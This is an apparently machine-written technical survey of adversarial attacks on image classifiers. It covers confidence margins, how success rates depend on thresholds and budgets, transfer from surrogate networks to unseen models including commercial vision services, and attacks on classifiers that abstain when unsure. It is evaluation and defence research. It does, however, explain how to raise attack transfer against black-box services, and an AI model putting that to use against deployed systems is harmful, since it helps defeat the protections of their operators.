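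An untargeted attacker can choose the wrong class, and the best choice may depend on κ. Suppose class A trails the correct class by 2 and gains 4 per unit of distance, while class B trails by 3 and gains 5. Class A's boundary is nearer, at a distance of 0.50 compared with 0.60 for B. But if the correct class remains the strongest rival throughout, reaching a margin of 4.6 takes a distance of 1.65 for A and 1.52 for B. An attack that finds the nearest wrong class and then raises its confidence would therefore perturb the input more than necessary. Zhang and colleagues deal with a related problem by estimating the distance to every class at each step, since the wrong class with the highest logit isn't always the closest.

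The linear formula is still a useful guide to what an evaluator should measure: how far the original is from the boundary and how fast the margin rises beyond it. An upper limit on that rate, called a Lipschitz bound, can turn the formula into a guarantee.

### Success as a curve

A fixed budget limits the confidence in a wrong class that an attack can reach on each image. In the example with m₀ = 2 and ‖w‖₂ = 4, a budget of 1 takes the margin to 2 and the confidence to 88.1 per cent, while a budget of 1.5 takes them to 4 and 98.2 per cent. The attack success rate at a confidence threshold τ is the share of images whose highest reachable confidence is at least τ.

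Suppose that an attack can bring five images to confidences of 0.55, 0.70, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.995 within the budget. Its success rate is 100 per cent at τ = 0.5, 60 per cent at 0.9, 40 per cent at 0.95 and 20 per cent at 0.99. Three evaluators who set τ at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 could therefore correctly report 100, 60 and 20 per cent for the same attack, model and budget.

The shape of the curve depends on how the budget compares with the distance to the boundary. If the budget is several times that distance, the attack pushes most images well past the boundary, and the curve stays nearly flat until τ is very close to 1. If the budget is barely enough to reach the boundary for most images, the curve drops as soon as τ rises above 0.5.

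A higher threshold can also help the attacker. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports attacks on six object detectors (networks that locate and label objects in a picture) at several confidence thresholds. Raising the threshold increased attack success on every detector, probably because the attacker was trying to hide an object and only had to push its score below the threshold. On GDINO-Tiny, the success rate rose from 4.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.1 to 81.2 per cent at 0.4. The threshold also changed which detector looked safest. At 0.1, the attack succeeded more often on YOLO-World (11.1 per cent) than on GDINO-Tiny, but at 0.4 it succeeded less often on YOLO-World (23.1 per cent).

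Changing the budget can reorder models in the same way. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 networks trained to resist adversarial examples, 20 of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they moved the L2 budget away from the standard benchmark's value, 17 of those 20 shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget, but this curve counts any wrong label as a success, so it covers only one confidence level. With a confidence requirement, the success rate depends on both τ and ε, so two success rates can be compared only if both values are reported for each.

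### What raising κ did in experiments

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet of 2012 to the best networks of 2017. They drew 1,000 random images from the validation set and left out those that a network already misclassified. In a white-box setting, they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack and a variant called EAD-L1, which adds an L1 penalty to the distance so that the attack changes fewer pixels. To compare different values of κ, they chose a random target class for each image.

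With κ = 0, both attacks succeeded on almost every image for almost every network. Raising κ increased the distortion, and the success rate fell even though the only limit on distortion was the range of the pixels. Su and colleagues define a targeted success as an image that the network assigns to the target class. By that definition, a higher κ should not lower the success rate of a perfect attack, since the network also assigns every image with a margin of 40 to the target class. Presumably their software returned nothing when it missed the requested margin, and they counted the attack as a failure.

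The most extreme case was MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for mobile devices. At κ = 40 almost no attack on it succeeded, although at κ = 0 it was one of the easiest of the 18 networks to fool, judged by the size of the change needed. Su and colleagues conclude that success at a large κ can't be used to measure robustness, because logit ranges differ between networks. A margin of 40 is far more than any practical threshold requires. With 1,000 classes, a margin of 11.5 guarantees 99 per cent confidence, so MobileNet may well have made many errors with 99 per cent confidence that this test recorded as failed attacks.

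A more recent result suggests that, with a large enough perturbation budget, attacks often reach high confidence without being required to. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports projected gradient descent attacks on 14 classifiers, with no stated confidence requirement. It measures how well confidence separates clean images from attacked ones, using the probability that a random clean image gets a higher confidence than a random attacked one. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information. The probability was 0.370 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, 0.105 with 4/255 and 0.023 with 8/255. With the largest budget, the classifiers were therefore more confident on the attacked image in about 98 of 100 pairs.

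The CT image study by Balli and colleagues used four artificial logits. Its ceiling on κ was much lower, and success fell sharply once κ passed about 0.5. Below that, the examples already had more margin than κ required, so changing κ barely changed the attack. Anyone comparing κ = 0.1 with κ = 0.4 on this network would have wrongly concluded that requiring more confidence affects neither perturbation nor success.

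At κ = 0.01, the Carlini and Wagner attack changed the network's classification in 52 per cent of cases, averaged over five versions of the network trained on different parts of the data. The figure fell to 7 per cent when the network was defended by adversarial training, which uses new adversarial examples generated during training.

### Impossible, or just not found?

An attack can fail because no allowed change reaches the required confidence, or because the search missed one that does. Both kinds of failure lower the success rate, but a better attacker could still succeed in the second case.

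Balli and colleagues also ran the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. It fooled the original network on up to 75 per cent of images with changes too small to see. The Carlini and Wagner attack has no perturbation budget, so nearly every image that the single-step attack could fool also had a solution available to this stronger attack. If both attacks ran on the same images, the Carlini and Wagner attack missed a solution on at least a fifth of them.

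The gap is wider after adversarial training. The single-step attack still succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when it shifted each pixel by a tenth of the range, while the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded 7 per cent of the time. Adversarial training did stop almost all attacks that used shifts of up to about 0.01. But the 7 per cent mostly measures how often the optimiser found a change that worked. The artificial logits may explain the low rate, because they give the optimiser a poor gradient to follow.

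Another sign of a failed search is a success rate that falls as the budget grows. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack worse, because it still allows every change the smaller one did. In Su and colleagues' tests, the fast gradient sign method reached a chosen class less than 3 per cent of the time, and less often with a larger step. The method always takes one step of full length, so it can overshoot the target region. A version that took ten smaller steps did well on all 18 networks.

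Extreme model confidence can also disrupt the search. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes tests on film reviews of text classifiers whose logits were rescaled to make their confidence extremely high or low. Rescaling never changes the predicted class, so any altered review that fooled the original classifier would also fool the rescaled one. The rescaled classifiers nevertheless kept more of their accuracy under attack, because the signal guiding the attacks was noisier.

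An evaluator can catch some search failures without running a new attack. Any example that reaches 99 per cent confidence also counts at 95, and any example found with a small perturbation budget is valid with a larger one. If the measured success rate rises with the required confidence τ, or falls as the budget ε grows, the search has failed somewhere, and reusing the examples already found will correct part of the error. Starting the search for a high confidence margin κ from the solution for a lower one also helps.

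The remaining errors all make the defence look stronger than it is. If the search stops at 0.93 on the image that could reach 0.97, the success rate at τ = 0.95 comes out as 20 per cent instead of 40. Scionis and colleagues make the same point about distance. Every attack returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum, so a strong defence and a weak attack can produce identical results. They therefore run several attacks and keep the smallest change found for each image. The estimates kept getting tighter as they increased the total from 4,000 to 12,000 passes through the network per image. Running one attack for longer often improved the result very little, so their selection procedure limited some attacks to 100 or 200 passes and used the rest for new starting points, other target classes and other attacks.

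The same approach would work with a confidence requirement if the evaluator kept the highest confidence that any attack reached within the budget. If adding attacks no longer changes the curve, the remaining failures are more likely to mean that the required confidence is out of reach. Only a proof can establish that, as the argument from the pixel's range did for the single-pixel classifier.

### Networks trained to resist attack

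Adversarial training should make confident errors harder to cause, because it moves the decision boundary further from most images and tends to lower confidence in general. Grabinski, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) found in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* that adversarially trained networks were much less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on unaltered images.

A classifier can look better protected merely because its confidence is lower. Halving the logits of the linear classifier with m₀ = 2 and ‖w‖₂ = 4 leaves the boundary distance at 0.50 but raises the perturbation needed for 99 per cent confidence from 1.65 to 2.80. It also lowers the confidence on the unaltered image from 88.1 to 73.1 per cent, so an operator who wants the system to keep acting on such images has to lower τ. If the operator sets τ so that this image just passes, the attacker must reach a margin equal to m₀,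 which requires exactly twice the boundary distance, or 1.00 both before and after the halving. A fair comparison between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one should therefore set τ separately for each, so that both accept the same share of clean images.

Tests of adversarially trained networks rarely require attacks to reach high confidence. AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success, and Balli and colleagues report results for their retrained network only at κ = 0.01. Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to include no curve of attack success against required confidence for such networks.

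In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several established forms of adversarial training, attacked them using AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and let them decline the inputs they were least certain about. Three of the networks still classified between 50 and 55 per cent of the attacked images correctly. However, they could answer only 18 to 26 per cent of the inputs while keeping the risk of error at 5 per cent, because many of the wrong answers were as confident as the right ones. If uncertainty had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, they could have answered more than half of the inputs at the same risk.

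This test ran AutoAttack without requiring confident errors. An attack that aimed for them, with the same budget and a good enough search, would do at least as well, so the figures of 18 to 26 per cent are probably too favourable to the networks.

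## Confidence and transfer to models the attacker cannot see

An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can attack a surrogate instead, but controls the margin only on the surrogate. The simplest way to make the attack more likely to transfer to the target is to require a larger margin, κ, on the surrogate. This worked well in experiments on small networks, but the benefit was much less clear in a large test on commercial services.

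### Why a larger margin should help

Two networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries in slightly different places. If both boundaries are straight, it is easy to calculate the margin an example needs on the surrogate to fool the target too.

Let D_s be the shortest distance from the image to the surrogate's boundary, D_t the shortest distance to the target's, and θ the angle between these two shortest routes. If the attacker moves a distance d along the surrogate's route, only d·cos θ of it counts towards the target's boundary, so the example fools the target once d·cos θ exceeds D_t. On the surrogate, the margin of the wrong class starts at −m₀ and reaches zero at D_s, which makes it m₀(d/D_s − 1) at distance d. The κ needed for transfer is therefore

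κ = m₀ · ( D_t / (D_s · cos θ) − 1 ).

In the stop-sign example, m₀ is 4 and D_s is 2. Suppose the target's boundary is also 2 units away, but at an angle of 60 degrees, so that cos θ is 0.5. The attacker then needs a κ of 4, which means the surrogate must be 98.2 per cent confident in "speed limit" just for the input to reach the target's boundary. If cos θ is 0.2, the required κ rises to 16. At 90 degrees or more, no margin on the surrogate is enough.

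The distances and angle differ from image to image, so the κ required for transfer does too. As the attacker raises κ, it exceeds the required value for more images, and the transfer rate rises gradually.

Making the target confidently wrong requires an even greater distance. If the target's margin also rises by 2 per unit of distance along its own shortest route, the input must move 6.94 units along the surrogate's route for the target to reach 95 per cent confidence. At that distance, the surrogate's margin is 9.88, which corresponds to 99.995 per cent confidence.

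This argument assumes that similar changes make both models classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when the gradients of the two models are better aligned, which corresponds to a larger cos θ. The decision boundaries must also be fairly straight, because if they curve, a long step can carry the image through the region the target model misclassifies and out the other side. For a targeted attack, the chosen class, and not just some wrong class, must lie in a similar direction on both models. The necessary κ is proportional to m₀, so a value that works with one surrogate may be far too small or too large for another.

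### From an ordinary network to a distilled one

Carlini and Wagner tested how confidence affects transfer on MNIST, using two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the training data. They attacked one network with values of κ from 0 to 40 and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly with κ and levelled off near 100 per cent at a κ of about 20.

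They then repeated the test with defensive distillation applied to the second network. The examples still transferred, but the success rate reached 100 per cent only at κ = 40. They measured the margin on an ordinary surrogate in both experiments, so the distilled network's large logits do not explain why the necessary κ doubled.

The distilled network's more distant boundary explains part of this. In Carlini and Wagner's main tests, the average L2 distance to a randomly chosen wrong class was 1.76 on an ordinary MNIST network and 2.2 on a distilled one, 25 per cent further. The ordinary network's logits on unaltered images were small enough to keep m₀ below about 6 on average. With those numbers, the formula above raises the required κ from 20 to only about 26. The gradients of an ordinary and a distilled network may also be less well aligned than those of two ordinary networks, but the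 experiment did not measure this.

An attacker can use transfer to get past any defence that only hides its gradient, because the attack never needs that gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore argued that a defence must also break transfer. They asked designers of new defences to build high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and show that these fail on the defended one.

In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) repeated the distillation test with less complete success. For a randomly chosen target class, the Carlini and Wagner attack's success rate peaked at 87.4 per cent, at κ = 40, while their own attack, EAD, which adds an L1 penalty, reached 98.6 per cent at κ = 50. For each image's hardest target class, the best rates were 30.5 per cent for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 87 per cent for EAD. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 optimisation steps for each value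 of the constant c, a tenth as many as Carlini and Wagner used to compare loss functions. The shorter search may have left more images below the requested margin.

Chen and colleagues also tried the iterative fast gradient sign method, using the smallest budget that fooled the surrogate on each image. The resulting images fooled the distilled network less than 2 per cent of the time. They attributed this to the method having no confidence setting, and later work on edited photographs supports that explanation.

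### Detectors of edited photographs

Li and colleagues applied their stopping rule, under which an attack must reach the required margin or fail, to attacks on detectors of manipulated photographs. Earlier work had found that ordinary adversarial examples seldom transfer between such detectors, so the detectors seemed fairly safe from attackers without inside knowledge. Li and colleagues suspected that the examples failed to transfer because they were too close to the decision boundary, and tested this by raising the required margin step by step.

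Each test used 500 manipulated images, and the attack aimed to make the network classify them as originals. BSnet has three convolutional layers, and the filters in the first pick out fine detail. BC+net has nine convolutional layers, and VGGnet, a design borrowed from general image recognition, has thirteen. In some tests, the surrogate and the target were also trained on different photographs, one set from cameras and the other from phones and tablets.

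The table shows attacks made on VGGnet and tried on BSnet. Both networks detect median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Image quality is measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). A drop of 6 dB means the typical pixel change has doubled.

| Attack | Transfer, margin 0 | Quality, margin 0 | Transfer, margin 13 | Quality, margin 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
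| Carlini and Wagner | 8.4% | 69.1 dB | 91.2% | 48.1 dB |
| Projected gradient descent | 5.4% | 67.5 dB | 94.6% | 45.4 dB |
| Iterative fast gradient sign | 27.2% | 58.1 dB | 96.4% | 42.5 dB |
| The same, with momentum | 27.2% | 58.1 dB | 96.6% | 42.7 dB |

For the Carlini and Wagner attack, image quality fell by 21 dB, so the typical pixel change grew about elevenfold. But 48.1 dB is still only a root-mean-square change of about one brightness step out of 255. With BSnet as the surrogate and BC+net as the target, transfer rates rose from 0.2–23.4 per cent at a margin of 0 to 83.6–86.2 per cent at a margin of 100.

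Distortion rose along with the margin, so it could have produced these gains by itself. The results for intermediate margins help to separate the two. Among examples with nearly equal distortion, at a quality of 48 to 49 dB, those with larger margins transferred better. The sign method transferred 71 per cent of the time with a margin of 12, projected gradient descent 79 per cent with a margin of 12.5, and the Carlini and Wagner attack 91.2 per cent with a margin of 13.

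Distortion may also matter at a fixed margin. When all three attacks had to reach a margin of 12, the Carlini and Wagner attack transferred 50.6 per cent of the time at 54.6 dB, while the sign method transferred 71 per cent of the time at 47.9 dB. Overshooting could explain part of this difference, because the sign method takes coarser steps and can end well above the required margin. Between BSnet and BC+net, the corresponding rates at a margin of 50 were closer, at 56 and 60.6 per cent.

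A larger margin did not always give the best transfer at similar distortion. Li and colleagues compared their method with an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, so that the change depends less on how one network processes the image. On the median-filter detectors in the table, this attack transferred 51.8 per cent of the time at 48.3 dB, far below the Carlini and Wagner attack's 91.2 per cent at about the same quality. But between two copies of BSnet trained on different photographs to detect resizing, the random-resizing attack transferred 49.2 per cent of the time at 48.2 dB, compared with 32.8 per cent at 48.9 dB for the Carlini and Wagner attack with a margin of 40. The two methods work differently, and Li and colleagues suggest combining them.

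Attacks transferred least often when the surrogate and the target differed in both design and training photographs. At the largest margin, 78 to 85.6 per cent of attacks still fooled detectors of median filtering. Against detectors of resizing, only 17 to 40 per cent transferred at a margin of 400, with an image quality of 31 to 34 dB.

### Where a larger margin stops helping

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017), who helped develop EAD, attacked a well-known, adversarially trained MNIST network. The training protected it against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and a public competition held attackers to the same limit, which Sharma and Chen dropped. They used 1,000 test images and built their examples on three undefended networks of the same design at once, expecting that a change that fools several models is more likely to fool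 another.

| κ | Carlini and Wagner, targeted | EAD, targeted | Carlini and Wagner, untargeted | EAD, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 27.4% | 4.9% | 39.9% |
| 30 | 69.4% | 85.8% | 71.3% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 92.9% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| 70 | 34.8% | 67.2% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

Success rises in all four columns up to κ = 50. At κ = 70, it collapses for both targeted attacks but stays near 100 per cent for the untargeted ones.

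One possible reason is that the optimiser could no longer reach the requested margin and so had no image to send to the target model. Chen and colleagues give this explanation for a similar decline in their distillation test. It also fits the distances in Sharma and Chen's results. At κ = 70, the successful EAD images had moved an average L2 distance of 10.4 when the attack had to reach a randomly chosen class, but only 7.7 when it could reach any class. The optimiser may still be able to reach the margin for the easiest class when it cannot do so for a random one.

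Another possible reason is that the images went past the chosen class's region on the defended network and landed in a different wrong class. That would lower targeted success there even if every attack had met its confidence requirement on the surrogates. The success rate on the surrogates at each κ would distinguish the two explanations.

The same pattern appears with a different optimiser, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the attack into one problem about distance and another about the margin and solves them in turn. An ADMM attack transferred best to a distilled MNIST network at κ = 50, with a success rate of about 98 per cent for a random target class. Larger values of κ lowered the rate because the attack could not reliably reach them even on the undefended surrogate.

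Li and colleagues found a smaller decline in transfer. When they used BSnet as a surrogate for BC+net in resizing detection, the Carlini and Wagner attack transferred 82.4 per cent of the time at a margin of 50, 85.2 per cent at 80 and 80.4 per cent at 100. Nearly every attack reached the required margin on the surrogate, so failed attacks cannot explain the decline, and the loss must have occurred on the target. Li and colleagues suggest that some images had moved so far that they crossed the target's boundary a second time, back to the correct side.

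When these two networks were swapped, so that BC+net was the surrogate, a larger margin raised transfer only from between 0 and 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this to a gradient on BC+net that had almost vanished. The choice of surrogate can therefore matter more than the margin. Sharma and Chen also found that the choice of surrogate had a large effect. The targeted Carlini and Wagner attack at κ = 30 transferred 69.4 per cent of the time when they used three undefended networks as surrogates, but only 4.8 per cent when they used one. The three-network examples were also more distorted, with an average L2 distance of 4.9 compared with 3.2, so agreement between the surrogates may not explain the whole difference.

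Sharma and Chen claim that their examples transfer with little visible distortion. Their example pictures of untargeted attacks use κ = 10, where only 39.9 per cent of the EAD examples fooled the defended network. At κ = 50, the targeted EAD images had an average L2 distortion of 7.7, slightly more than the 7.4 of the iterative sign method, which transferred 75.1 per cent of the time. At κ = 30, however, EAD transferred more often than the sign method and with less distortion, succeeding 85.8 per cent of the time at an L2 distortion of 5.2. But to be both inconspicuous and reliable, the images would need a far higher success rate at κ = 10 than either attack achieved.

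### Four commercial vision services

In all these experiments, the surrogate and the target shared a small set of classes and usually had similar training data. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer without either advantage by sending adversarial examples to image-recognition services run by Amazon, Google, Alibaba and Baidu.

One task was to recognise objects and the other to classify the gender of people in photographs. For each task, the researchers combined nine attacks with 20 versions of the surrogate and applied all 180 combinations to the same 200 images, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. Google's service did not offer gender classification, so they tested only the other three services on that task. The surrogates for objects covered only ten classes and were trained on about 500 photographs of each, although some started from a network already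 trained on all of ImageNet.

A commercial service returns a list of labels with scores, and its labels rarely match the surrogate's. For an image of a baseball, Amazon's service might return "sports" with a higher score than "baseball". Mao and colleagues matched the labels by hand and ignored labels that scored below 50 per cent for Amazon and Google and below 10 per cent for Alibaba and Baidu. They counted an example as misclassified if no label for the original object remained, and as matched if a label for the surrogate's wrong class appeared.

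The table gives the average rates for objects over all the settings with surrogates from ResNet, a common family of image networks. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

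Mao and colleagues then asked which examples were more likely to succeed. For every example, whichever attack had produced it, they computed two measures of confidence on the surrogate. The logit gap, which they call "scaling-sensitive κ", is the logit margin of the wrong class. The softmax gap, which they call "scaling-insensitive κ", is the probability of the wrong class minus the next highest probability. They chose these names because rescaling the logits usually changes the softmax gap much less than the logit gap.

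They sorted the examples into five levels by softmax gap, and separately by logit gap. For each level, they divided its share of the successful examples by its share of all examples. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to the chance of success at that level. The chance of success rose almost linearly with the softmax gap on every platform, but it rose clearly with the logit gap only on Baidu.

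Mao and colleagues also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with different values of κ on four surrogates and sent the results to Amazon and Baidu. A larger κ did not always help. On one surrogate, raising it from 60 to 200 produced about a quarter fewer examples and did not improve the misclassification rate on Amazon. They conclude that κ is neither a good measure of transferability nor a good tool for increasing it. They contrast this with the 18-model study by Su and colleagues, which found that a larger κ slightly improved untargeted transfer.

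### Can both results be right?

Differences in logit scale explain part of the conflict. Mao and colleagues pooled examples from surrogates that differed in design, depth and whether they were adversarially trained. The same logit gap means different things on different networks, so pooling the examples can hide a relationship that is strong within each network. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by measuring every margin on one network, as Li and colleagues did within each test. But scale cannot explain the flat result on Amazon, where κ varied on a single surrogate.

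That result has more to do with the range of κ. With two classes, a logit gap of m gives a softmax gap of

(e^m − 1) / (e^m + 1) = tanh(m/2).

The softmax gap rises with the margin, from 0.46 at m = 1 to 0.91 at m = 3 and 0.99 at m = 5, so the two measures always rank examples in the same order on a single two-class network. But the softmax gap magnifies differences near the boundary and squeezes together everything beyond a margin of about 5. If transfer rises steeply just past the boundary and then flattens, the softmax gap will look like the better predictor. Between κ = 60 and κ = 200 the softmax gap is 1 to many decimal places, so the flat result on Amazon agrees with the rest of Mao and colleagues' findings.

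The softmax gap can't explain transfer in general, though. In Li and colleagues' test on VGGnet, raising the required margin from 12 to 13 increased the transfer rate of the Carlini and Wagner attack from 50.6 to 91.2 per cent, while the softmax gap at the required margin rose only from 0.999988 to 0.999995. On MNIST, transfer between Carlini and Wagner's two networks kept improving up to a required margin of κ = 20, although a margin of 5 already guarantees a softmax gap of 0.94 with ten classes. In both cases, an attacker who used the softmax gap to decide when to stop would have stopped much too early.

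The fixed number of optimisation steps explains why fewer examples are produced at a large κ, but it probably doesn't explain the flat transfer rate. Mao and colleagues divide successes by the number of examples sent to the service, so they don't count attacks that produce no image. The remaining images were the easiest to push to a large margin and should transfer at least as well as the rest. In an experiment that counts every attempted attack, the step limit would make the success rate fall at a large κ, as may have happened for Sharma and Chen at κ = 70.

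The mixture of attacks is a more serious problem for the softmax result. Some of the nine attacks look for the smallest change and stop at the boundary, where both gaps are near zero. Others use a whole perturbation budget and often go well past the boundary. The softmax gap may therefore partly reflect which kind of attack made an example, and so how much distortion it contains. Distortion was itself a strong predictor, with a correlation above 0.8 between the L2 size of the change and the misclassification rate. In the main comparisons, Mao and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ = 0 to treat all nine attacks alike, and its misclassification rate was about 12 percentage points below that of the single-step sign method. They acknowledge that an attacker might do better with a large κ.

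The random-noise test also supports this. Mao and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 times per image until the surrogate misclassified it. This method used no gradient and required no margin, yet it caused more misclassifications on every service than the average attack. Noise of that size, about 25 brightness steps, may just make pictures harder to recognise, in which case the surrogate contributed little.

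The statistical evidence against the logit gap also does not fully support the conclusion drawn from it. In a regression on the five levels, each step up in the softmax gap raised the success ratio by about 0.010 (interval 0.004 to 0.014), and each step up in the logit gap raised it by 0.005 (interval −0.005 to 0.015). Only the softmax result is statistically significant, but its interval lies entirely inside the interval for the logit gap, so the data are compatible with equal effects.

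The remaining difference is in the targets. Two MNIST networks trained on halves of one dataset probably learn similar boundaries between 3s and 8s. The boundaries of a ten-class surrogate and a service with far more labels may be much less alike, and in the formula for straight boundaries, most of the extra margin does not transfer when cos θ is small. More accurate surrogates were not reliably more useful either. Starting from a network trained on all of ImageNet improved accuracy by roughly 5 per cent and raised the matching rate by 2 percentage points, but lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points.

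A large κ is therefore sensible when the surrogate closely resembles the target, but risky otherwise. An attacker can reduce the risk by training a second local model, not used in the attack, and raising κ only while transfer to that model improves. This would detect a κ that the optimiser cannot reach or one that moves images too far, but it can't show how much the real target differs from both local models.

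Transfer rates are also a poor measure of whether the target makes a confident mistake. In the experiments on MNIST and on edited photographs, any wrong label from the target counts, however small its lead. For an example to count as misclassified on the commercial services, it is enough for the correct label's score to fall below the cut-off. The matching rate is a better measure because it counts only examples for which the service gives the surrogate's wrong class a score above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, that happened for an average of 10 per cent of the examples sent to Google and 3.8 per cent of those sent to Amazon. Those averages describe the services in 2022 or earlier, and they include many attacks that did not require a margin even on the surrogate.

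## Classifiers that decline to answer when confidence is low

An adversarial example that fools an unseen classifier may leave it only slightly more confident in the wrong class than in the right one. The classifier's operator can guard against such examples by having it decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold τ, and a person might look at the input instead. An attack then succeeds only if the classifier's answer is wrong and its confidence is at least τ. The protection this gives depends on how confident an attacker can make the classifier in a wrong answer, which most evaluations of attacks do not measure.

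### Two error rates

A classifier that refuses every input never gives a wrong answer, so an evaluator has to report how many clean inputs a classifier refuses as well as its error rate under attack. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a public contest with rules covering both. Contestants had to supply a model that tells birds from bicycles and never makes a "confident mistake", which meant naming one class when every member of a human panel named the other. The model could abstain on any adversarial input, but it had to label at least 80 per cent of a private set of clean images correctly.

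*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) expresses the same idea using two error rates. The clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels or refuses. The adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it mislabels without refusing.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 clean images, answers 930 correctly, refuses 50 and confidently mislabels 20. Within the perturbation budget, an attacker can cause a confident wrong answer on 200 of the 930 and on 20 of the 50. The classifier still refuses the other 30 under any such attack. The clean error is 7 per cent, counting refusals as errors. The adversarial error is 24 per cent, counting only confident wrong answers, including the 20 images that were already mislabelled.

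Other researchers combine the two concerns in one number. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts an image as a failure if the classifier refuses or mislabels the clean version, or if an attacker can make it give a wrong answer without refusing. In the example, that gives 27 per cent. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, define the confidence-thresholded robust test error as the number of confident errors divided by the number of images that can pass the threshold under some allowed change. In the example, that is 240 out of 970, or 24.7 per cent.

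The choice of measure can matter more than it does here. For one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues report 62.7 per cent by their own measure, but 47.6 per cent when they consider only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

Their measure does not penalise refusals of clean images, so they limit those refusals separately. They set the confidence threshold τ so that the classifier refuses at most 1 per cent of the clean images that it would have labelled correctly. They choose τ using 1,000 held-out clean images and no adversarial ones, so it isn't tuned to any particular attack. Allowing 2 or 5 per cent instead improved robustness only slightly.

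### Why ordinary attacks understate the risk

Suppose that class 1 is correct and that an attacker can choose between two altered images. The classifier assigns the three classes probabilities of (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) for the first image and (0.10, 0.88, 0.02) for the second. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is 3.91 for the first image and 2.30 for the second. An attack that maximises this loss therefore returns the first. With τ = 0.8, the classifier refuses that image and the evaluator records a success for the defence, even though the classifier would have accepted the second image and misclassified it with 88 per cent confidence.

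Working with logits does not necessarily solve the problem. The usual untargeted loss compares the highest wrong logit only with the correct class's logit. The difference is 3.20 for the first image and 2.17 for the second, so this attack also returns the first image, which is the wrong choice. The logit margin compares class 2 with all the other classes, including class 3. It is 0 for the first image and 2.17 for the second, which ranks them correctly. With only two classes the problem disappears, because lowering the probability of the correct class raises that of the wrong one.

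The same thing happens if the classifier has a separate "abstain" class instead of a threshold. *Playing it Safe* (2019) discusses DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. A step can cross the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one but still land where the classifier abstains. A modified attack, DeepFool-Abstain, estimates two boundaries for each wrong class, one with the correct class and one with the abstain class, and looks for a step that crosses both.

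### The MaxConfidence attack

In 2018, Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed MaxConfidence, an attack designed for classifiers with a confidence threshold. It runs a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeps the most confident result. According to the *attacks module* documentation for CleverHans, a software library that includes the attack, this achieves the highest possible failure rate at every threshold above 0.5, provided the underlying optimiser is optimal.

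Class probabilities sum to one, so any class with a probability above 0.5 is the predicted class. For a threshold τ above 0.5, an attacker can therefore cause a confident error exactly when some allowed change gives a wrong class a probability of at least τ. Finding the highest probability that any wrong class can reach settles this for every such threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to know which τ the operator chose.

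The argument fails at lower thresholds. Suppose τ is 0.4, class 1 is again correct, and the attack can choose between two images with class probabilities (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.30, 0.45, 0.25). An attack that maximises the probability of class 2 chooses the first image, which the classifier still labels correctly. With the second image, the classifier would have answered class 2 with confidence 0.45, which is above the threshold, so the error would have been accepted.

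The requirement for an optimal optimiser is hard to meet on a deep network, so here too an evaluator should run several attacks and keep the strongest result for each image. *New CleverHans Feature* calls this attack bundling. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, reporting either attack alone gives an error rate of 50 per cent, while bundling them gives 100 per cent.

The report tested this with MaxConfidence on an MNIST network with some resistance to L∞ changes of up to 0.3. A projected gradient descent attack of 1,000 small steps caused more confident errors than one of 40 larger steps. Bundling both with random noise was slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone, and adding several random starting points made the bundle stronger still.

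MaxConfidence also takes a lot of computation, because it needs nine targeted attacks per image with ten classes and 999 on ImageNet. Stutz and colleagues instead use a single attack that maximises the highest probability among all the wrong classes. This takes much less computation, but each gradient step targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability. As in the linear example with two competing wrong classes, that class may not be the one that can reach the highest confidence, so the attack needs several starting points.

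### Confidence from adversarial training

A threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to be less confident than right ones. An attacker can easily remove that difference on ordinary networks. When Stutz and colleagues attacked such networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the thresholded robust error was at least 99.9 per cent on all three at the standard L∞ budgets.

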